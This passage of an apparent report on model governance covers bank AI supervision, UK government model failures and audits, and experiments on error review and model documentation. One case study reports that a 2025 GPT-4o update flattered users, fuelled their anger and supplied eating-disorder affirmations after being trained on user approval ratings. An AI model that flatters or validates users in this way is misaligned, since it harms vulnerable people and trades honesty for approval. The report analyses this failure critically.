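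Others have tried to fill the gap. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. State attorneys general want Congress to act, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

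### Canada's broader guideline

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took nearly the opposite approach. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) is dated 11 September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks, foreign bank branches, insurers, and trust and loan companies, whereas the 2017 version applied only to deposit-taking institutions. It excludes federally regulated pension plans because OSFI supervises them under a separate framework.

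The old guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", including models for administration or human resources, as the law firm DWW explains. It names AI and machine learning, and it covers both models a company built and models it bought. The definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot that drafts memos. When companies complained during the consultation that it was too broad, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad".

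Under E-23's broad definition, Canadian banks will have to identify their generative models and rate the risks, which they can do before anyone has agreed on what a correct memo looks like. The definition doesn't explain how to validate a chatbot, and nobody knows how well the banks will manage that, since E-23 is not yet in force. A US bank may decide to identify and rate its generative models too, but SR 26-2 gives no guidance on how.

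## Four model failures and what their documentation showed

Inquiries into failed models often draw on minutes, emails and interviews that would otherwise have stayed private. Three of the cases below come from the British government, and the fourth from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### The West Coast rail franchise, 2012

In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited four companies to bid for the right to run trains between London and Glasgow for at least 13 years. Bidders offered payments to the government, and the department chose mainly by the total value of those payments. A company could therefore win by promising more than it could afford in later years, and then walk away. To guard against this, the department could require the bidder's parent company to commit a loan, larger for riskier bids, that would cover losses and guarantee the payments.

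When the competition opened, the department had no tool for working out how large a loan to ask for. Officials had no time to build one, so they reused a model they had built to design a separate scheme for adjusting payments when the economy grew faster or slower than expected. The model ran a franchise's finances through 500 possible economic futures. It received no extra quality assurance when its purpose changed, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, led the official inquiry but could not establish exactly when, or at what level, officials decided to reuse the model (Department for Transport, *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, 2012).

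The model converted figures that included future inflation to 2010 prices and produced a loan figure in 2010 prices. Officials read the result as if it included inflation. They calculated a loan of £252 million for one bidder, First Group, when the figure with inflation would have been about £355 million, or 41 per cent more. Laidlaw put the understatement at nearly 50 per cent and noted that its size depended heavily on when a franchise might run out of money. One of the inquiry's formal findings describes the mistake the wrong way round.

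Officials also made inconsistent assumptions about how strongly rail revenue follows the economy. The model used a factor of 1.4, but the department used 1.8 when it adjusted the bidders' revenue forecasts for risk. The department wanted loans large enough that a franchise would fail in no more than 22 of the 500 scenarios (4.4 per cent). Accountants working for the inquiry estimated that, with a factor of 1.8 throughout, a franchise with the loans the department requested would have failed in about 150 of them (30 per cent). The lower factor may have been reasonable, since it came from newer guidance that the department later adopted, but using both made the target meaningless.

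Officials then abandoned the calculation. On 27 June 2012 a committee reduced First Group's requirement to £190 million and asked its rival Virgin for £40 million, although the department's calculations showed that Virgin needed no loan. The department had told bidders in February that it would use the model to set the loans, but none of the 14 people at the meeting mentioned that guidance.

Many people could have caught at least part of this. The analysts who built the model appear to have believed that checking whether the results made sense was somebody else's job. Officials remembered internal reviews of the model, but Laidlaw found no document describing them and no record of a model audit. Outside reviewers gave the competition a green rating in July without examining the loans. The department's external lawyers noticed that the committee might have broken the published rules and told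 the project leader and the in-house lawyers within days, but nobody formally took the warning further.

The bidders had the strongest motive to check the model, and they asked for more information about it. Officials refused to release the model, partly because they had built it for internal use and thought bidders might challenge it. Virgin went to court anyway, and the department discovered the errors while preparing its defence.

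The written record also misled senior officials and the minister. A paper for one committee stated that First Group's loan reflected "the view taken by the Department following" its risk adjustments. The version for a more senior committee omitted those words, so the loan appeared to come directly from the adjustments. Later papers, including the minister's briefing, stated that officials had calculated the loan from the 500 scenarios to keep the failure rate at 4.4 per cent. Officials also shortened the already brief draft minutes of the June meeting before finalising them. A fuller template for these papers would have helped little if officials had used it to give the same account.

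The department cancelled the competition on 3 October 2012 and paused three others. By December it had spent an estimated £8.9 million on running the competition, preparing for court and reviewing what went wrong. The Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013) put the direct cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, mostly in compensation to bidders. Laidlaw did not try to work out whether First Group would have won without the errors. He could not compel anyone to produce documents, and the department could not supply its emails in time for a full search, so his account of the model is better supported than his account of who knew what. The affair prompted the Macpherson review.

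### School funding for 2024-25

The Department for Education uses a national formula to divide money among state schools in England. It publishes provisional allocations in July and final ones in December, when it has up-to-date pupil numbers. To make sure the July figures will not exceed the budget, officials first do an affordability calculation. They multiply the planned funding per pupil in each local authority by the number of pupils they expect there, add up the results and compare the total with the budget.

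In February 2023 the forecast of pupil numbers still listed Cumbria, a local authority that the government was about to replace with two new ones. The code for the affordability calculation already looked for the two new authorities. It found no pupils under either name and ignored the entry for Cumbria, so the total left out every pupil in the area. The planned rates therefore looked affordable, but with the missing pupils restored, the cost was £370 million, or 0.62 per cent, over the budget.

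The department asked Peter Wyman, a senior accountant, to review what had happened. Wyman (2023), in *Independent review to assess the error*, found that a simple comparison with a known pupil total would have exposed the mistake. Officials had seen a low total but were not alarmed because they expected numbers to fall that year. Analysts also ran the calculation twice, but they assumed both times that the inputs were correct, so the results matched.

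The department had stricter checks that Wyman thought would almost certainly have found the error. But staff applied them to tables intended for publication. The affordability calculation was an internal step, so it did not go through these checks, even though an error in it could distort every published figure. Wyman recommended applying the same checks to any internal figure on which a critical process relies.

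The forecast's use of the old Cumbria was, in Wyman's words, "well flagged and acknowledged", but nobody had written down which authorities the code was written to handle. The two teams worked closely, and one had asked the other for the data rather informally. The department's internal review recommended a formal specification for such requests, stating the expected data and format, and added that an email could be enough. A data log of the kind the AQuA Book requires might not have helped, because an entry giving the source and date of the forecast would have been accurate.

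Wyman also concluded that the process was well defined and that staff had followed it throughout. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the prescribed steps would presumably have passed them.

The department issued corrected allocations on 6 October 2023, and its most senior official apologised in writing, according to Hansard (2023). The education magazine Tes reported that the average increase in funding per pupil fell from 2.7 to 1.9 per cent. Schools had not yet received the money, so the error mainly caused disruption. The head of a school leaders' union, quoted in Schools Week's *DfE made 370m error in school funding calculations*, thought many academy trusts and local authorities had probably used the wrong figures to plan their budgets.

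Wyman's review is short and relies heavily on the department's own investigation, which he tested in meetings with officials and with help from two modelling experts elsewhere in government. The department accepted all his recommendations, as Acland-Hood (2023) told MPs in *NFF letter to the Education Select Committee*. Neither document shows whether the new checks work.

### Exam grades in 2020

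In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to ensure that students still received grades and that, as far as possible, the national spread of results resembled that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were much higher overall than past results, so Ofqual used a model to bring them closer to those results.

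For a large group of students, the model started with the school's recent results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' order of rank, without using the grades teachers had proposed. Suppose a school had entered 20 students for A-level chemistry in each of the past three years and none had received the top grade. If this year's group had a similar record, the student ranked first would probably not receive the top grade, however good they were. Students in groups of five or fewer received the grades their teachers had proposed, and grades for slightly larger groups combined the two methods.

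Ofqual documented all this at length. It held a public consultation, compared several versions of the method, tested them on 2019 data and analysed how the results affected different groups of students. Its interim report on the 2020 grades, published on the day of the A-level results, ran to more than 300 pages and disclosed a serious weakness in the tests. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual had used the order of the students' actual exam marks, which probably made the model look more accurate than it would be with teachers' rankings. Even then, the model often missed a student's exact grade, though it was usually within one grade.

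The A-level results released on 13 August showed that the model had lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' grades. Students protested in the streets, and many pointed out that students at private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, were more likely to keep their teachers' grades. On 17 August Ofqual and the government abandoned the model and gave each student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent in 2019. Universities had to find places for students they had already turned down, and employers could no longer easily compare the 2020 grades with those of other years.

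The model largely met the standard the education secretary had set, because it kept national results close to those of previous years. But a grade is also a judgment about one person, and universities use it to decide whether that person may study medicine. Few students would accept having their grade limited by the results of earlier students at their school. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told MPs that September that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever find the arrangement acceptable.

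In July the House of Commons Education Committee had called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to help scrutinise it, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. The clearest warning came from Scotland, where the government abandoned a similar method on 11 August after a week of protest. That was two days before results were due in England, and ministers there responded by promising easier appeals.

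Publishing the technical report earlier would have given critics several weeks to object and might have persuaded ministers to change course. More documentation of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the report already described nearly every feature that later angered students, and Ofqual's staff knew about those features when they wrote it.

### OpenAI's flattering update, 2025

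On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

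In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more detailed account. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and this update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new measure weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

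Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. They released it, and OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

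The trial with users involved real people using the product for their own purposes, but it was not an independent check. It measured whether they liked the answers, and so did the new signal that had caused the trouble. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well. The Department for Education had made a similar mistake when it ran its calculation twice on the same faulty data, so the second run could not expose the fault.

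OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, but the company had not made this a test that an update had to pass before release. OpenAI also admitted that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had planned for. This matters because flattery that would only mildly irritate someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed may be dangerous to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication.

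The public could not have known about the testers' concerns at the time. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently, and its release notes gave little detail. The programmer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared its second to a good "outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service fails. The second statement is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake, but OpenAI chose what to include, and no outside investigator interviewed the testers or examined the scores. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

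### Which checks failed

| Failure | Did the model meet its specification? | Did it suit its use? | Would better documentation have prevented the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail franchise | Largely, for its original purpose | No | Partly |
| School funding | No | Yes, once corrected | Probably |
| Exam grades | Largely | No | Probably not |
| GPT-4o update | No | No | Only if someone had to act on it |

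The school funding error was the clearest failure of verification, because everyone agreed that the calculation should cover all of England and it did not. A 2012 interim report by HM Treasury defined the terms slightly differently and placed the accuracy of a model's data under validation. By that definition, the missing pupils would count as a validation failure, but the remedy would still be to compare totals.

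The exam model was a failure of validation, and the franchise model mostly was too. The rail officials might have avoided the inflation error if the model had come with a short assurance statement warning that its results were in 2010 prices and that nobody had tested it for sizing loans. The statement could not have stopped the committee from setting its own figures, which broke the published rules but was not a fault in any model. It also would not have told the project team much about the model's original purpose, because members of the team had known since early in the competition that it was not built for loans.

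The update to GPT-4o both broke a written rule against flattery and served some users badly in a way that OpenAI's tests were not designed to detect. A record of the testers' unease would have made little difference by itself, since the people who approved the release already knew about it. The record might have mattered if OpenAI had required them to investigate the concern and write down an answer before releasing the update. That would have come closer to the effective challenge that US bank supervisors want.

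In all four cases, someone knew something important before the model caused damage. The rail team knew the model's original purpose, the supplier of the pupil forecast had flagged Cumbria, Ofqual understood how its method treated strong students at weaker schools, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong. Documentation helps most when the person who needs a fact doesn't have it, as with the pupil forecast. When decision-makers know the fact and go ahead anyway, someone else needs the authority to stop them.

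Inquiries leave out models that work, and they tend to cover failures that a rival company was ready to sue over or that angered large numbers of students. Laidlaw warned against assuming that the flaws he found were common across government, though he could not be certain they were confined to one competition. The National Audit Office's *Reform of the rail franchising programme* later found that the department had improved its management of franchising, but this general finding does not show which checks caught which errors.

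Hindsight also makes the errors look easier to find than they were. Wyman observed that the officials who lost Cumbria were following a process that had worked without error in previous years. They also had hundreds of other details to worry about, while a reader of his review can focus on one. Hindsight calls for the same caution in judging OpenAI's response to its testers. Suppose the testers felt uneasy about 10 of the company's last 50 updates and only one of those 10 turned out badly. Their unease would be worth investigating, but blocking all 10 would have held back nine good updates. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise concerns about updates that turn out to be fine, so the April case alone doesn't show how much weight their doubts deserve.

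## What audits found when they checked government models

Auditors, unlike inquiries, can examine models that nobody has complained about. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) examined how well departments were following the principles that came out of the Macpherson review almost nine years earlier.

For the study, the auditors surveyed the finance directors of 17 departments, all of whom replied. They also searched for public information about 75 models, taking every fourth one on the registers of four departments (business and energy, education, work and pensions, and tax). They carried out 12 case studies in the same four departments, on subjects such as oil and gas revenue, student loans and tax credit fraud. For these, they read the documentation and interviewed each model's developer, assurer and owner, as well as people who used the results.

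The 75 models came from registers that listed 301. If they are treated as a random sample, a finding of 60 per cent implies a true figure between about 50 and 70 per cent for those four departments. The auditors chose the 12 case studies partly for variety, so these can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

### What outsiders could find out

The 17 departments had 962 business-critical models on their registers, from two at the Foreign Office to 189 at the Ministry of Defence. Macpherson's team had heard of just under 500 in 2013, but the totals are hard to compare because departments count different things. Fourteen used all three of Macpherson's criteria, which concern a model's role in funding decisions, its importance to the department's plans and the harm an error could do. Nine of those 14 added details, such as a minimum sum of money. The other three departments used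 only some of the criteria. The National Audit Office counted at least six definitions. Some variation makes sense, since a loss that would barely affect the defence budget could be serious for a small department.

Treasury rules state that "transparency should be the norm in the development and use of all models". The auditors found no public information at all on 45 of the 75 models. For the other 30, they found some of the following:

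| Information available | Models (out of 75) |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 24 |
| Method | 17 |
| Assumptions | 14 |
| Inputs | 12 |
| Changes from earlier forecasts | 10 |
| Alternative scenarios | 7 |
| Details of uncertainty | 4 |
| The model itself | 0 |

So even people who could see a forecast could seldom learn how wrong it might be. The search may have missed documents published under another name, and Macpherson had accepted that the right degree of openness varies from model to model.

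It was often hard to find out that a model existed. HM Treasury published a list of departments' models in 2013. Since then, only nine of the 17 departments had published their own registers, and only four of those had been updated since January 2017. In 2021, the latest published list of models the Department for Work and Pensions relied on was still the one from 2013.

### What the auditors found inside departments

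Departments had approved all the case-study models for use, but some did not meet their own department's standards. Some departments could not produce an agreed definition of a model's intended use, or evidence that its data, calculations and assumptions suited that use. Government models, like general-purpose AI, can therefore lack a stated use, although a department can fix this by writing the use down.

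The assurer often worked alongside the people who built the model, including in every case study at the Department for Work and Pensions and most at the tax authority and the Department for Education. Some of these assurers took no part in developing or running the model, but others did. A close colleague may understand a model better than an outsider would, but is also more likely to share the builder's assumptions.

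Officials told the auditors that they had too few people with the right skills, and that gaps in documentation made models hard for outsiders to understand. Some commissioners also allowed too little time and money for checks. To work around some of these problems, the business and energy department had set up a network of independent assurers, and the Department for Work and Pensions had rebuilt some models in more widely available software so that more of its staff could support them.

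The National Audit Office found that many of the models had good enough documentation for a qualified stand-in to run and review them. Others had no technical guide, or an out-of-date one. Some had no assurance plan or no log of data and assumptions, and some assurance records were not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked the model properly. In a few cases, only one analyst knew how to operate the model fully.

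Few of the models came with a detailed analysis of uncertainty. For most, analysts produced a best estimate and tested how it changed when they varied a few important assumptions. The forecast of losses on three Covid loan schemes included a fuller analysis. The government had guaranteed loans of £71.6 billion, and the best estimate was that it would lose £19.8 billion, but the scenarios ranged from £14.6 billion to £25.4 billion. From the best estimate alone, officials would not know that the loss could plausibly be £5.6 billion higher.

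Modellers blamed their software, a lack of time and a lack of demand from the people who used their results, including Treasury officials. The Treasury's top official, Sir Tom Scholar, later told MPs that a model which does not explicitly address uncertainty "is deficient". But when the auditors read departments' submissions to the Treasury for the 2020 Spending Review, they found that departments had supplied what it asked for, usually a best estimate and an explanation of how they reached it.

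Departments also rely on models run by other public bodies. Fourteen of the 15 departments that oversee such bodies left them responsible for checking their own models. The business and energy department once accepted the energy regulator Ofgem's estimate of overpayments in a heating subsidy without reviewing it, and was unaware of weaknesses in the sample and the main assumptions. It was more careful with the Covid loans, telling the state-owned British Business Bank how much assurance it expected and commissioning the Government Actuary's Department to audit the model.

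The largest errors the report describes, of £800 million and £45 million, were in two forecasting models. The National Audit Office found them in separate work, an audit of the 2020-21 accounts of a department it did not name. Members of the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody independent had verified them. The department corrected both errors before it published its accounts.

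Cat Little, the head of the government's finance profession, gave a slightly different account at a hearing in March 2022, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of evaluation and financial modelling* (2022). She understood that the department's finance director had done some initial checks, which led to the discovery during the audit, but she agreed that this was too late. She expects a model's users to check it first, then an independent specialist, and only then the auditors. The two errors are good evidence that review within a team can miss very large mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens. The auditors said they regularly find errors in departments' models but gave no rate.

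### Why earlier reports were more positive

In the summer of 2014 HM Treasury asked departments to rate their own progress on Macpherson's recommendations, on a five-point scale from red to green. Nineteen organisations replied. The Treasury reported in March 2015 that 74 per cent of them had an average score in the top two grades.

Three years later the Government Actuary's Department (GAD) checked departments' annual reports for signs of progress and published the results in its newsletter. Twelve of 18 departments said they had clear guidance and documentation for quality assurance, up from five of 19 in 2014. Thirteen said they had a suitable framework in place, up from 12.

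These reports and the 2022 audit can all be right, because they measured different things. The highest score in 2015, 84 per cent, was for guidance and documentation, but Macpherson had asked departments only for a plan to put these in place. A department could fairly rate its plan green while one of its models still had no technical guide. An annual report is even weaker evidence, because it can confirm that a framework exists without showing that anyone uses it. In 2021 the auditors asked to see the documents for particular models, and some of those documents were missing.

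The lowest score in the 2015 report, 53 per cent, was for having a single owner who could vouch for each model. Nearly every organisation had appointed owners, but not all the owners were satisfied with the checks on their models. Departments rated themselves, and were evidently willing to admit some weaknesses.

The reports seem to conflict on registers of models. GAD wrote that all 18 departments had published a list of their models by 2018, while the National Audit Office found that eight of 17 had published nothing since the Treasury's list of 2013. GAD may have counted the 2013 list. It also found that 13 of the 18 departments had not updated their lists since 2014.

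### Whether following the rules improves decisions

The National Audit Office did not fully audit any model for its study, so its case studies can't show whether the forecasts were accurate or whether ministers made better decisions as a result. A badly documented model may forecast well if its only analyst is careful. Errors can also occur when staff follow their process, as happened when the Department for Education left Cumbria out of the school funding calculation.

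A researcher might be able to test whether the checks work by seeing whether models with high quality assurance scores forecast better. The business and energy department gave each model a score and expected at least 90 per cent from its business-critical ones. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, compares some departments' forecasts with what later happened.

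The comparison would need care because departments tend to check their riskiest models most thoroughly, and these may also be the hardest to get right. A forecast of oil revenue, however well checked, will probably miss by more than a forecast of vehicle tax. Accuracy is also only part of what matters, because a better forecast has no effect if the minister would have made the same choice anyway.

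One case study connects a modelling practice to a decision. During the pandemic, the Department for Work and Pensions forecast its workload under several economic scenarios. Planners used the range of forecasts to identify staff they might need to move, and trained them in advance. The auditors did not measure how much difference this made.

### Who was responsible for the standards

The auditors found no single body responsible for modelling standards across government. HM Treasury had published the Aqua Book in 2015 but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it. The working group that wrote the book told the auditors that it was not responsible for deciding when the book should be reviewed. The Government Analysis Function had no routine way of monitoring what departments did and lacked the staff to do so. It had asked for £4.9 million for 2021-22, but the Treasury did not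 consider the bid because the scope of that year's spending review had changed. The budget stayed at £1.3 million.

At the March 2022 hearing, the Public Accounts Committee asked who was ultimately in charge. Sir Ian Diamond, the head of the Analysis Function, replied that he and Little "would expect to ultimately own that", then added that "the ownership is within Departments". Little said that when the Treasury used departments' models, it asked how the departments had assured them but was "not specifically checking" whether they had followed the Aqua Book.

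The committee published its report, *Use of evaluation and modelling in government* (2022), that May. It concluded that no single body was upholding the standards, that departments were not meeting the transparency requirements, and that they relied too heavily on central estimates. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2022), the government agreed to all the recommendations.

By June 2023 the government considered two of the three recommendations on modelling implemented, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2023). For the first, the Analysis Function had introduced a yearly assessment of how well departments follow its standard. This gives one body a view across government, but departments still assess themselves, as they did in 2014. The committee had also wanted an agreement on funding, but this was still unsettled.

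In the second recommendation, the committee had asked the Treasury to routinely require departments to provide a range of plausible outcomes. The progress report cites a revised standard for finance teams but mentions no such requirement. In both cases, "implemented" seems to mean that officials had written new guidance or set up a new process, which is little evidence of whether the models had improved.

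The third recommendation, for clear principles on publishing models and registers, took longer. The government had promised the principles for summer 2022, but Diamond (2022) wrote to the committee that November to explain that the date was a mistake for summer 2023. The principles appeared in October 2023 in an *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023), which advises departments to publish their lists at least once a year but still lets each department set its own threshold for what counts as business-critical.

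Some of the checking now happens inside departments. The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) is a guide to help their audit committees question how staff check models. HM Treasury has said, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that government internal auditors examine the Treasury's business-critical models every 12 months. The 2022 audit and the committee's work predate the 2025 edition of the AQuA Book, so they can't show whether its firmer rules and new approver role have changed what departments do.

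Rules on documenting AI could run into the same difficulties. If a law required developers to report "serious" risks but let each company define the word, one developer might count any help with hacking and report six risks, while another might count only attacks that could kill people and report one. Readers could not tell from the reports which model was more dangerous. If the law also let companies rate their own compliance, a developer might give itself the top rating for having a testing policy, whether or not it had tested its latest model. Someone would have to set common definitions and ask to see the test records.

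Developers may be harder to regulate than departments, which all work for one government and don't compete for customers. But the Aqua Book was only guidance, and a law backed by fines might produce more consistent records. A regulator would still have to look for breaches. In 2021 HM Treasury did not know how far departments were following the modelling standards, and it had no plans to repeat its 2015 review to find out.

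## Experiments on review, explanation and documentation

The National Audit Office could see whether a department had checked a model, but not how many errors the checkers had missed. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many of them people find. Other experiments test whether explanations help people judge a model, and whether documentation changes what users do. Government rules on quality assurance assume that review, explanation and documentation all work.

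### How many errors reviewers find

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students each inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63 per cent of the errors on average and overestimated how well they had done. They then met in 20 groups of three, which found 83 per cent. The groups only pooled errors that their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had spotted.

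If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the students had missed them independently, the groups of three would have found about 95 per cent of them. The groups fell well short of that, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

Reviewers may not need to meet, since the gain came from pooling their findings. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of every possible trio of students who had worked alone, and estimated that a trio would have corrected 81 per cent of the errors. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) studied 59 experienced computing professionals and found that the most effective methods used pairs who tested a program separately and then combined their findings.

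*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average error detection rate of 60 per cent across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Experience doesn't seem to help much. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a study in which 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average, found 37 per cent of 15 planted errors. Fewer than one in ten noticed the three hardest.

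Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets containing students' own mistakes. Inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 per cent. They caught 69 per cent of the slips, such as typing the wrong number, but only 48 per cent of the errors that came from a wrong plan. The river that the council forgot was closer to a planning error than a slip. Two checking programs flagged almost none of either kind.

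A government assurer usually has more time than these students, and can read the documentation and question the analyst. But a business-critical model may be far larger than a classroom spreadsheet. A closer match is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), in which 288 researchers in 103 teams had up to seven hours to check published social science studies. The average team missed 85 per cent of the coding errors that the organisers already knew about. Of the teams working without AI, 94 per cent ran the original code and got the published numbers, so reproducing published numbers is weak evidence that they are right. The teams had other tasks and no reward for finding errors, so paid assurers might do better.

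The experiment also compared ways of using AI. Teams without AI found 1.7 major errors on average, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found 0.7, and teams that had to let ChatGPT do nearly all the work found 0.2. But Brodeur and colleagues ran these sessions in 2024, and AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents on real software bugs. The best agent caught 80 per cent of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change, and 64 per cent of those they had found only afterwards. The second result is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever checks people made at the time.

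Combining AI reviewers also catches more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not turn up more errors, so a second review helped only if it came from a different model.

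All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A reviewer can notice an omission more easily when given a list of what should be there, which is one practical argument for the AQuA Book's lists of required documents.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers also had flaws of their own. A department that used such a tool would still need someone to check the comments.

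### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at spotting its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could also see the model's formula, which in most of the experiments added $350,000 for each bathroom.

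People who saw a simple formula, based only on floor area and the number of bathrooms, were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not make better use of its predictions. The researchers also included a few strange apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

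The exception was an experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms essentially removed the difference. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd apartment. An assurer could easily try both remedies by writing down a rough answer before opening a model and setting up automatic warnings for unusual inputs.

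The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so they resembled a model's users more than its assurers. But the researchers used the formula much as an assurer would. They could see that it gave a lot of weight to bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose its weakness. Access to a model's workings may therefore help a specialist find faults, even if it distracts someone who only wants a price.

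A language model's explanation is not part of the calculation in the way that the $350,000 was. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that such an explanation is fluent text that may not describe how the model reached its answer. It cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the sources.

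*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with AI, whether or not it was right. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its estimated probabilities or an explanation by an expert or a language model.

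| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | Over 87% (implied by the other figures) | Under 50% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone. At least 15 of those points came from people accepting correct answers, and people who saw the explanations still failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones.

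The results may conflict with those of the other studies because the tasks differ. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a person needs to check an argument, so a good explanation can lead them through it. A policy briefing seldom contains that much, and neither does the explanation of an official decision that a citizen may have a legal right to receive. Reviewers of a frontier model should probably check the model's explanations of its answers as well as the answers themselves.

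### Whether documentation changes what users do

Developers who share AI models often publish a model card, a short document on the model's training, testing and intended uses. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2022, 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training but only 17 per cent had one on limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards and found that about 60 per cent mentioned unsuitable uses. This might be an improvement, but the later sample is small and the two studies counted different things.

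Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affected downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They then compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

The researchers added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent, with a margin of error from 11 to 48 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday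 should have affected the comparison models too. Together, the results are weak evidence that fuller cards attract users.

Downloads are also a poor measure of whether documentation works. If a model card convinced people that the model was unsuitable for medical advice, downloads might fall.

Newer studies have looked more directly at readers. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that writes fuller risk reports for AI models. Its creators developed and tested it with 181 developers, designers and media professionals. The reports led people to choose models more cautiously than the risk sections of ordinary model cards did. This is better evidence than download figures that documentation can affect a decision, although a cautious reader might also reject a model that would have suited them.

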